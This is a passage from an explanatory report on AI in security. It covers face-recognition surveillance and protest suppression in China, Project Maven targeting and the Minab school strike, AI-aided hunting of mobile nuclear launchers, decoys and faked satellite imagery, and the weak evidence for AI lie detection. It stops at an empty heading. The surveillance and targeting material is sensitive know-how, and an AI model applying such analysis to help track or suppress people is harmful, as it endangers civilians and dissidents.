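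Democracies also buy such tools. A bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Beraja and colleagues used to trace exports, covers government purchases of AI surveillance technology in 75 countries. In one deal, Brazil's federal police bought Israeli data-analysis software, which they used to seize drug smugglers' assets. Some democracies restrict biometric identification by law. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about domestic surveillance.

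When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked American practitioners which uses of AI should be off limits, 52% chose mass surveillance, the lowest share for any option, while 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The question was about preventing escalation or large-scale harm, so some respondents may not have chosen surveillance because they saw it as a different kind of problem.

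### Unrest, police purchases and later protests

Purchases of face recognition don't prove that it reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to measure whether it does. They combined the contracts, signed between 2013 and 2019, with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

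When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

Something else, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people from gathering but doesn't itself give the police a reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose among 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest that the weather helped to explain was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

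Testing whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest rose across prefectures during weather that usually makes it more likely. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more face-recognition AI, the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where they had accumulated more of both AI and high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone had no such effect, which fits the idea that pictures are of little use without a way to identify the people in them.

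AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't weaken the effect of the weather. This counts against the alternative explanation that well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

The result is still less solid than the one about purchases. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so some other difference between them may explain part of the effect. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but it is significant at the 5% level once the researchers control for population. In average weather, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference to unrest. The study is therefore better evidence that face recognition reduces sudden outbreaks of unrest than that it lowers the general level of protest.

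Censorship might also distort the count of protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's reports give similar totals, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive types of event.

### Does AI make autocracy durable?

Dafoe and others fear that AI could make authoritarian rule very hard to end. The argument holds only if AI can show the ruler what people really think and plan, identify opponents accurately enough for the ruler to act against them, and reduce the ruler's dependence on other people. Stopping opposition early must also be enough to keep the regime in power.

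People change what they say when they know who is listening, which makes it hard to learn what they think. If everyone praises the government, a model can't distinguish supporters from frightened opponents. Its training data has a similar fault, since past police cases show whom officers suspected and may reveal little about who was dangerous. Phone locations and payments are harder to fake than opinions. People too frightened to write to one another will also struggle to organise, so fear may protect a ruler for years while hiding how many people would join a protest once it began.

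Local officials make this problem worse because they have reasons to hide bad news. Beraja and colleagues mention the view that press reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local officials don't report. If surveillance lets those officials stop protests before anyone reports them, the central government loses that source of information.

False positives may trouble an autocrat less than a court. In the earlier example, organisers had a 90% chance of being flagged and everyone else had a 1% chance, so obedience was still much safer. A ruler could respond to a flag with little effort, by refusing a train ticket or sending an officer to the door. But wrongly arresting a million people could turn their families and colleagues against the government, including many who had no quarrel with it before. False positives are therefore a strong objection to arrests based on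 a model's output alone, but a fairly weak objection to milder pressure.

The most important question is whether AI frees a ruler from relying on loyal officials, and East Germany shows why. The Stasi was at its largest in the late 1980s, yet citizens began occupying its offices in December 1989, starting in Erfurt, and stormed its Berlin headquarters in January 1990. The Stasi had plenty of information about its opponents, but by then hardly anyone was prepared to use the force needed to stop them.

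Some evidence suggests that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. But each member of a smaller staff matters more. An administrator with access to the system can protect a plotter by deleting a name from a watch list, or look up the ruler's own movements. The ruler could use software to monitor the administrators, but somebody has to run that software too. The ruler would stop depending on officials only if machines could also make the arrests and maintain themselves.

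Even a regime that prevented every protest could lose a war, run out of money or split over who should succeed its leader. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They measured changes from one quarter to the next, but durability has to be measured over decades. A proper test would compare the survival rates of autocracies that adopted these systems early and similar ones that did not. Police have used face recognition widely for only about ten years, and models that can read a whole country's messages are even newer, so that comparison will not be possible for a long time.

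## Imagery intelligence: finding and following objects from above

Aerial and satellite images are easier to collect than to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review what its satellites photographed in a single day. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives this estimate and adds that the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more imagery.

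Producing and using imagery intelligence takes six steps, and AI helps much more with some than with others.

| Step | What happens | What AI can improve | What limits it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera, radar or heat sensor records a scene | Very little | Cloud, darkness, roofs, tunnels |
| Revisit | A satellite or drone returns to the same place | The choice of where to look | The number of satellites and their orbits |
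| Detection | An analyst or program marks a possible object | A great deal | The detail in the picture |
| Tracking | Somebody links sightings of the same object | A great deal, if looks are frequent | The gaps between looks |
| Interpretation | An analyst works out what the object is for | Some of the work | Missing context and deception |
| Decision | An official or commander acts | The speed of preparation | Time to check, and the flight time of weapons |

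Cameras need light and a clear sky, while radar works at night and through cloud. Neither can detect a vehicle inside a mountain. Revisit time, the interval between one look at a place and the next, depends mostly on how many satellites a country can afford. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States is building a constellation of hundreds of spy satellites, with launches planned through 2029.

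### Why searching and following are hard

Suppose a government wants to find missile trucks in an area of 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain. If a program divides the area into squares 100 metres across, it has to classify 50 million squares. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it raises about 5,000 false alarms each time it searches the whole area. If there are 100 trucks and the program finds 90, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

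A second look with a different sensor helps a lot. If it rejects 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the trucks, the analysts are left with 81 trucks and 50 false alarms. But every extra check loses some real trucks. This calculation also assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a timber lorry with a long covered load might cause a false alarm on both.

The government then has to track what it has found. After a 30-minute gap in coverage, a launcher that can drive at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres.

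| Gap since the last sighting | Greatest distance moved | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 km | 2 km² |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 km² |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 km² |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 km² |

Halving the time between satellite images cuts the area a vehicle could have reached to a quarter, so adding satellites can help more than improving the software. Better software still helps because heavy vehicles mostly keep to roads, and a program with data on the roads and a unit's habits can rule out most of that area.

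### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

The best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which puts many sources of information on one map. CSIS describes programs that mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes. The operator can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target, order a strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved the data between them by hand. American forces in the Middle East were feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024.

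Much of the gain therefore comes from joining systems together, whether or not the image analysis is sophisticated. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Language models now let them question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

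The published results on speed are impressive but hard to compare. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's imagery agency, said that during an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) also quotes him on the Army's hope that units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, an average of 3.6 seconds per decision.

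In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a cell with more than 2,000 staff did during the invasion of Iraq. Maven accounts for some of the improvement, but so do two decades of other advances in computers and communications, and the smaller cell was not under fire.

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. But this figure measures how fast the military could process and strike targets, and many of them may have been on lists long before the war.

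Estimates of the number of users are also uncertain. In May 2025, Whitworth said there were 20,000 active users. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 a year later relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In the Middle East command, 13,000 people had accounts but only 2,500 logged in at least a few times a week, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. If that ratio held everywhere, 80,000 accounts would mean about 15,000 regular users.

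There is much less public evidence on accuracy. In older tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The software has surely improved since, but no comparable recent figure is public. Even a recent figure for overall accuracy would not show the burden on analysts, which depends mostly on the false positive rate, as in the search example.

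### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

The target data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and wrongly labelled the school as a military site. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the military apparently did not check the data well enough against newer images before the strike. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note because the systems holding the information were not connected (The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*).

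Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor's sources blame humans. The article notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer who did not compare old and new pictures would have had little reason to doubt the label. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

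These accounts are compatible, because a person can make the original mistake and a fast system can leave too little time to catch it. If 1% of a target list is out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day hits one wrong place, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten. Image software is also good at comparing two photographs to find a new wall. The military could probably have used AI to catch this error if it had required such a comparison before every strike.

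### Could AI expose mobile nuclear missiles?

Some analysts think AI could expose the trucks that carry part of Russia's and China's second-strike forces, making a disarming first strike possible.

For such a strike to work, the attacker has to find the launchers, follow them until its weapons land, and destroy nearly all of them at almost the same moment. It also has to be confident beforehand that it can do all this. Against 100 launchers, an attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each one should expect five to survive, and has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%.

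The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the trend nevertheless favours the attacker. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can collect many more kinds of signal. They accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge, but argue that mobility protects missiles less than it used to, and that more accurate weapons have already made fixed, hardened silos vulnerable.

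The opposing case starts with the fact that a truck carrying a launcher can move while a missile is in the air, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was when the missile was fired. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, used a RAND model to calculate how many warheads an attacker would need for each launcher. With a flight time of ten minutes, covering one truck takes three of the largest American submarine warheads or five of a smaller type. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough. Even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from only a few minutes' flight away.

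Better image analysis does not shorten a weapon's flight to its target. Geist and Lohn conclude that the attacker would have to station weapons near the launchers, which the other side would notice and find alarming. They see some hope in this, because two countries could agree to keep such weapons beyond a certain distance and verify compliance.

In 2018 Geist and Lohn also described the necessary target recognition and combination of sensor data as "forbiddingly difficult". That part of their case is weaker now that Maven combines well over a hundred sources for ordinary military operations. But following trucks deep inside Russia, where American drones can't loiter, is still much harder.

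Satellites would have to do most of that work. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers and found that a working system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, which the United States could afford. But MacDonald also found that the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to upset the nuclear balance.

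*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could lower these costs. Much of the price of a satellite or missile goes to engineering, testing and paperwork. If AI did most of that work, a country with a large lead in AI might cut its military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s while its rival's costs stayed the same. MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars would then fall to a few tens of billions. The same radar satellites could also look for the surface wakes of submarines.

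A tenfold saving would remove the objection about price. It would do much less to answer the one about countermeasures, since a tunnel hides a truck from 500 satellites as well as from 50. Pimpale's argument also depends on the attacker being able to destroy submarines and silos, prevent the victim from launching on warning, and build a missile defence that can stop whatever survives. AI would have to make all of these cheaper before the rival caught up.

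Surprise would make an attack on mobile launchers easier. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons during peacetime, at locations an attacker already knows. Tracking becomes critical only once a crisis begins and the launchers disperse. A government that worries about satellites can therefore protect itself by keeping some launchers on the move at all times, though this would cause more accidents and make its rival more nervous.

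The Iran war provides the best recent evidence on hunting mobile launchers. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that after five weeks of bombing, American intelligence judged roughly half of Iran's launchers to be intact. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong", but even Israeli officials thought 20–25% were still working. Iran had hidden launchers in tunnels and caves, and its crews moved after firing.

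Iran's missiles were not nuclear, and an attacker with nuclear weapons could destroy launchers over a much wider area than American bombs did. In most other ways the attackers in Iran had the easier task, because they controlled the sky, flew drones over the country and had weeks to correct their mistakes. A nuclear first strike would have to do better than they did, in under an hour, against a country with working air defences.

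A disarming strike on Russia's mobile missiles therefore looks very unlikely for years to come. China has more reason to worry. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's silos would probably not survive an attack without better early warning, and says its missile submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than Russian or American ones. If that is right, China depends more on its truck-mounted missiles for deterrence than Russia does.

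Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, because it leaves both sides uncertain. Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. By 2018, worries about American tracking had apparently helped persuade it to build a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Because silos can't move, their commanders would be under pressure to fire before enemy warheads arrived.

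*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also predicts that countries confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its missiles is more likely to automate its warning systems or let local commanders launch. The article acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence for this yet, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into this area. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 76% of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability.

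### Watching missile sites and data centres

Arms inspectors can use the same kinds of pictures for an easier job. They don't need to know where a truck is at this minute, and a false alarm leads them to look again rather than starting a war. Buildings are even easier to monitor because a factory or data centre takes months to build and stays where it is, so a cloudy week only delays detection.

Governments may one day want to limit the largest AI training runs, which need large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of new data centres, chip factories and power plants as highly feasible in less than a year. Heat sensors could help show whether a data centre is in use, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep the building within a narrow temperature range. States could make secret underground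 sites less likely by adding the geophysical methods they already use to detect digging.

It is harder to judge from an image how large a data center is than whether it exists. Suppose a picture shows 100 cooling units on a roof, and each could remove between one and two megawatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the building could support a load of 100 to 200 megawatts. An analyst could narrow that range with planning documents or the capacity of the power line.

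Satellite images probably can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that data centres may even be confused with other industrial buildings. Better image software can't recover information that the roof hides. Satellites are therefore most useful for identifying which buildings inspectors should ask about.

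Even governments with the best satellites can make large errors, as estimates of Iran's surviving missile launchers show. The American estimate was that about half had survived, while the Israeli estimate was 20–25%. If Iran had started with 400 launchers, the two counts would differ by at least 100. Much of the gap seems to come from definitions. The American figure may include launchers that bombing had buried but not destroyed, which Israel left out.

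By early May, American intelligence had found that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. A launcher behind a blocked entrance in April could therefore be ready to fire a month later, and parties to a treaty would have to agree in advance whether to count launchers that are blocked in.

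Old images also help inspectors. Anyone who compared images of Minab taken years apart could see the new walls, and the same method can show that a civilian factory has added guard towers or a missile garage. Commercial image archives let researchers and small countries without satellites make these comparisons. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents to the nuclear questions named this kind of monitoring as AI's most significant benefit.

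### Decoys and fabricated pictures

An opponent can deceive an observer by changing what is on the ground, for example with decoys, or by altering the image file. Iran used decoys and underground sites to preserve its launchers during the war (i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*).

Decoys that an attacker can't tell from real launchers increase the number of warheads a first strike needs. If a country with 100 real launchers adds 400 such decoys, the attacker has 500 targets. At three warheads per target, the number Geist and Lohn calculated, it needs 1,500 warheads, nearly as many as the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side.

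AI could help either side in this contest. A program that follows a vehicle for weeks might detect that it never refuels or that no crew visits it, which would suggest it is a decoy. But small changes to a picture that a person would overlook can make image-recognition programs misread it. At one of RAND's workshops in 2017, a group that included a prominent specialist in generating fake images argued that this vulnerability is built into most machine learning, so states would always be able to hide launchers from it. Another group, mostly nuclear experts, thought AI could track them. The owner of the launchers has one clear advantage because it can test its disguises in private on its own software, while the attacker may not learn that its program failed until the missiles are launched.

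Fabricated satellite images can mislead people without anyone changing what is on the ground. Until recently, few people could make a convincing fake, so satellite images were a good check on rumours and doctored videos. On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users choose a place, type what they wanted to see there and get a realistic picture of it. Google withdrew the tool a day later, after people shared images that appeared to break its rules, and said it would work on stronger safeguards.

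Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that Google's tool refused few requests. NPR, the American broadcaster, easily made pictures of a fire on Kharg Island in Iran and a flood at the US Capitol. The researcher Henk van Ess got everything he requested, including an image of a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater.

Removing one tool doesn't remove the ability to fake such images. Early in the Iran war, months before Google's launch, Iranian media carried fake pictures of a damaged American base in Bahrain. Whoever made them appears to have used Google's AI to add the damage to real Google Earth images.

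Forgery threatens a journalist who finds a picture on social media much more than an intelligence agency that receives pictures directly from its own satellites. The agency knows where its pictures came from, and a forger would have to break into its systems to replace them. The best defence for the journalist is to get the original from the company that owns the satellite and compare it with another company's picture of the same place on the same day. This is slow, and during a crisis a false picture of a burning oil terminal could move markets or start calls for retaliation within an hour.

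National security practitioners take the problem seriously. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to rank the dangers of AI-enabled information operations. On average, influence campaigns that AI runs and adapts by itself ranked first, narrowly ahead of both fake intelligence products that sway decisions in a crisis and a loss of confidence in intercepted signals and imagery as evidence. The ranking shows what respondents fear, not how often forgers have fooled an agency. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which may have affected the results.

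Arms control would suffer if people stopped trusting satellite images, even if no forgery fooled an inspector. A government that had built a forbidden missile site could dismiss a genuine photograph of it as AI-generated, and much of the public would have no way to tell whether that was true. Satellite companies could make this harder by cryptographically signing each image when the satellite takes it, so that anyone could detect later changes. A signature would not expose a decoy, such as a plywood missile, because the photograph itself would be genuine.

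## Lie detection in people: why it lags behind the other capabilities

Of the security capabilities on Dafoe's 2018 list, lie detection seems to have advanced least. When a minister says that his country has no hidden missiles, he can't prove that he is sincere, so the other negotiators still have to judge him by his words, voice and face. Developers of hacking agents and face-recognition programs can check most of their systems' answers, but developers of lie detectors often can't, because the speaker may be the only person who knows whether he was lying.

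### Four meanings of lie detection

Companies, police forces and researchers use "lie detection" for four different tasks. The first is detecting stress, from signs such as a fast pulse or a strained voice. The second is detecting concealed knowledge, for example whether a suspect recognises the stolen watch among five similar ones. An examiner can do this only if she knows a detail that an innocent person would not. The third is detecting intent to deceive, where the speaker wants others to believe something he thinks is false. The fourth is checking whether a statement is true, by comparing it with records, photographs or other testimony.

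Suppose a witness to a robbery sincerely picks the wrong man out of a line-up.

| Task | What the examiner learns about this witness |
|---|---|
| Detecting stress | Whether she is nervous, which she may be for many reasons |
| Detecting concealed knowledge | Nothing, because she is hiding nothing |
| Detecting intent to deceive | She is sincere |
| Checking the statement | She is wrong |

A perfect detector of intent would clear a witness who sincerely identifies the wrong man, and he might go to prison. People can also tell the truth while trying to deceive. For example, a burglar tells the police that the money is in the garage, believing it is in the attic, but his partner has moved it to the garage.

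Only the third task is lie detection in the strict sense. AI is already useful for the fourth because a program can check an official's claim about a factory against years of satellite images without judging whether the official is sincere.

### People and polygraphs

People are poor at judging whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged statements without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

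Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students. People who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared two explanations, and the evidence better supports a scarcity of good signs of lying than a tendency to look for the wrong ones. Psychologists have tested 158 possible behavioural signs, and most have no link with lying.

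A polygraph records bodily processes such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The most thorough assessment of it is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee used 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as a staged theft, and concluded that the polygraph could tell liars from honest people at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" if they had not been trained to beat it.

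The committee measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen honest person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The median in laboratory data was 0.86. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in real investigations, because laboratory subjects risk little and examiners in real cases often know the other evidence.

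A polygraph measures stress, and examiners use it to infer intent. That inference can easily be wrong, because an honest person who fears that nobody will believe him may react much as a liar does. The committee cited evidence that this can happen to truthful members of stigmatised groups.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test works badly when liars are rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of any real polygraph. An agency could set this test to catch most of the spies or to raise few false alarms, but not both.

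| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to raise few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of all who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The figures are sound. Both columns add up to 10,000, and recalculating with the committee's statistical model and an index of exactly 0.90 gives about 1,660 and 40 false alarms, close to the committee's 1,598 and 39.

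The stricter setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly and catch no spies. A seller's claim of "99% accuracy" therefore means little without separate error rates for liars and honest people.

A test that catches eight spies with only eight false alarms can wrongly flag no more than about one loyal employee in 1,250. The test in the first column wrongly flags one in six. Adding a second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, but an employee whose heart races in one interview will probably react the same way in the next. The committee found no serious studies of combining tests.

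The same test is far more useful in a criminal case. If suspects already have a 50% chance of being guilty, a test with an index of 0.80 that is set to catch half of the liars is correct for 81% of the people it flags. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, it is correct for 0.4% of them.

Leak investigations fall between these cases. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that around 50 officers on the American Joint Staff took polygraph tests after news stories about depleted weapons stocks. If one of the 50 was the source, a test with the error rates in the first column would probably flag that officer and about eight innocent colleagues.

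Agencies may still find the polygraph useful because people who believe in it sometimes confess, and others may not apply for the job. That benefit comes from the test's reputation and is little evidence of its accuracy. The committee warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions, which would help the spies who pass.

### What software can find in words

Researchers have tested lie detection software most thoroughly on text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and combined the results of 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4% where half of the statements were lies. Trained people who score statements by hand, using checklists of features such as the amount of detail, reach about 70%. Several unrelated methods therefore reach between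 70% and 75%, and the researchers suspect a ceiling on accuracy.

Even 74% may overstate how well the software works. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid workers wrote the fakes. A program can do well on these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Only 12% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify.

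Accuracy also falls on new material. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on independent data, and those results were 4.7 percentage points lower on average. Some programs did no better than chance when the subject changed, for instance from false opinions to false intentions.

Larger models haven't removed the ceiling so far. In the review, large language models did 1.2 points worse than older statistical methods, perhaps because most researchers asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. The review's search for studies ended in March 2025, so it includes none of the much stronger models of 2026.

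*Lie detection and language models*, a blog post by Philosophy bear (2026), reports a more hopeful result. The experiment used a public database of videos in which 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, first honestly and then dishonestly. People who watched the videos could tell whether a statement was true only 51.8% of the time. The blogger fed the transcripts to a small open-weight model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier judged 74.8% of the statements correctly.

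The classifier's accuracy rose to 87.4% when it had to pick the false statement from two by the same speaker. OpenAI's much larger ChatGPT 5.6 Sol scored 69.2% when asked directly about the same pairs. The classifier reached 94.3% when given the speaker's other two statements as labelled examples, but the blogger considers that figure provisional because information about the answers may have leaked into the test.

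These scores are impressive for so little data, but an interrogator rarely has two statements of which exactly one is false. The classifier also seems to have detected whether the speaker really liked the person, rather than whether the speaker was lying. The blogger drew this conclusion because the pattern that separated true from false praise did not separate true from false criticism.

A dictator who wanted to learn which ministers secretly despise him wouldn't need a general lie detector. But he would need honest statements from ministers for comparison, and they have good reason never to make any. If his detector were 75% accurate and few ministers were disloyal, most of the ministers it flagged would be loyal.

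### Voices and faces

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared lie detection from words, voices and faces on two sets of videos. One contained 121 clips from real trials. The other, which the blogger later used, contained 320 videos of people describing someone they knew. The researchers trained and tested most of the programs separately on each set, but gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only a few examples.

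| What the program used | Trial clips | Staged videos |
|---|---|---|
| Words (a small trained language model) | 76% | 68% |
| Sound | 68% | 62% |
| Picture | 82% | 54% |
| Words, sound and picture | 83% | 60% |
| Words (GPT-4o) | 80% | 56% |

Facial movements look like the best signal in the first column and the worst in the second. The researchers think this is because the speakers in court were unrehearsed and their faces showed when they were lying, whereas the other speakers could control their faces.

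Another possible explanation is the labels. Nobody knew for certain who had lied in court, so the creators of the trial set mostly treated a guilty verdict as proof of lying and an acquittal as proof of honesty. A program trained on these labels may learn what kinds of defendant juries convict. If clips of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, it may also score well by recognising faces. The truth is much better known in the staged videos, and 54% accuracy on 320 of them is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

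Airport security has already tried to read faces on a large scale, using human observers. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 teaching staff to look for 94 signs, including micro-expressions, which are facial movements that last a fraction of a second. Critics objected that the agency had started the programme without scientific evidence that it could work, and that the programme led to racial profiling. Software may detect micro-expressions more reliably than a guard can, but this won't help if micro-expressions don't indicate lying.

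General AI models have also judged whether people in recordings were lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, when the share of liars was realistic.

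A model can score far below chance if it calls most honest people liars and few of the speakers are lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Its accuracy would be 53% if half of the speakers were lying, but 23% if only one in 20 were. A newer model might call fewer people liars, but it would still have to tell liars from honest people.

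### Bodies and brains

The evidence on bodily signals is older. In 2003 the National Research Council thought computers might score polygraph charts better than examiners, but they had not yet done so in research or practice. It also considered voice quality, facial expressions and measurements of brain activity. Some of these looked promising, but none had outperformed the polygraph.

Scientists have to infer a lie from a brain scan, just as they do from the weak outward signs, because the scan shows activity in regions that people also use for remembering, concentrating and worrying. The person must also keep still during an MRI scan, so MRI is poorly suited to questioning anyone who refuses to cooperate.

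Eye-tracking is cheaper and already on sale. In 2020 an adviser to Converus, which makes the detector EyeDetect, said he did not use it himself because the data were still limited and came "mostly from one laboratory" (The Intercept, 2023).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that the Pentagon wants to try again, with a detector for vetting employees and finding insider threats. According to Newsroom America, the $30.3 million would fund five years of work on AI scoring and contactless body sensors, but Congress had not yet approved it in late September.

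The plan may be less ambitious than it sounds. Earlier slides showed tools for analysing text, voices and faces. But Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the responsible agency has since said its current polygraph research uses no large language models, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis. The slides also included other software that looks for deceptive patterns in language, which the agency did not mention.

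### Trials at borders

iBorderCtrl, a research project with European Union funding, and AVATAR, a system from the University of Arizona, brought automated lie detection to border control. In both, an animated figure on a screen questions travellers while software looks for signs of deception. iBorderCtrl analysed small facial movements, and AVATAR combined several signals, including the voice and eyes. MIT Technology Review considers the psychology behind this generation of detectors even weaker than the research behind the polygraph.

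Lie detection is hard to test on real travellers at a border because officers never learn about most of the lies that worked. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to pretend that they are smuggling something. They then know who is lying, but the volunteers risk nothing if they are caught, so even a respectable accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how well the method works on real smugglers.

Serious liars are rare at borders too. Detectors that work from text have a ceiling of roughly 75% accuracy. If a detector correctly identifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest people, and one traveller in 100 is hiding something, then 97% of those it sends for a second interview are honest. Officers might accept this if the interview takes two minutes, but they couldn't reasonably refuse entry based on the result.

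### How a detector changes accusations

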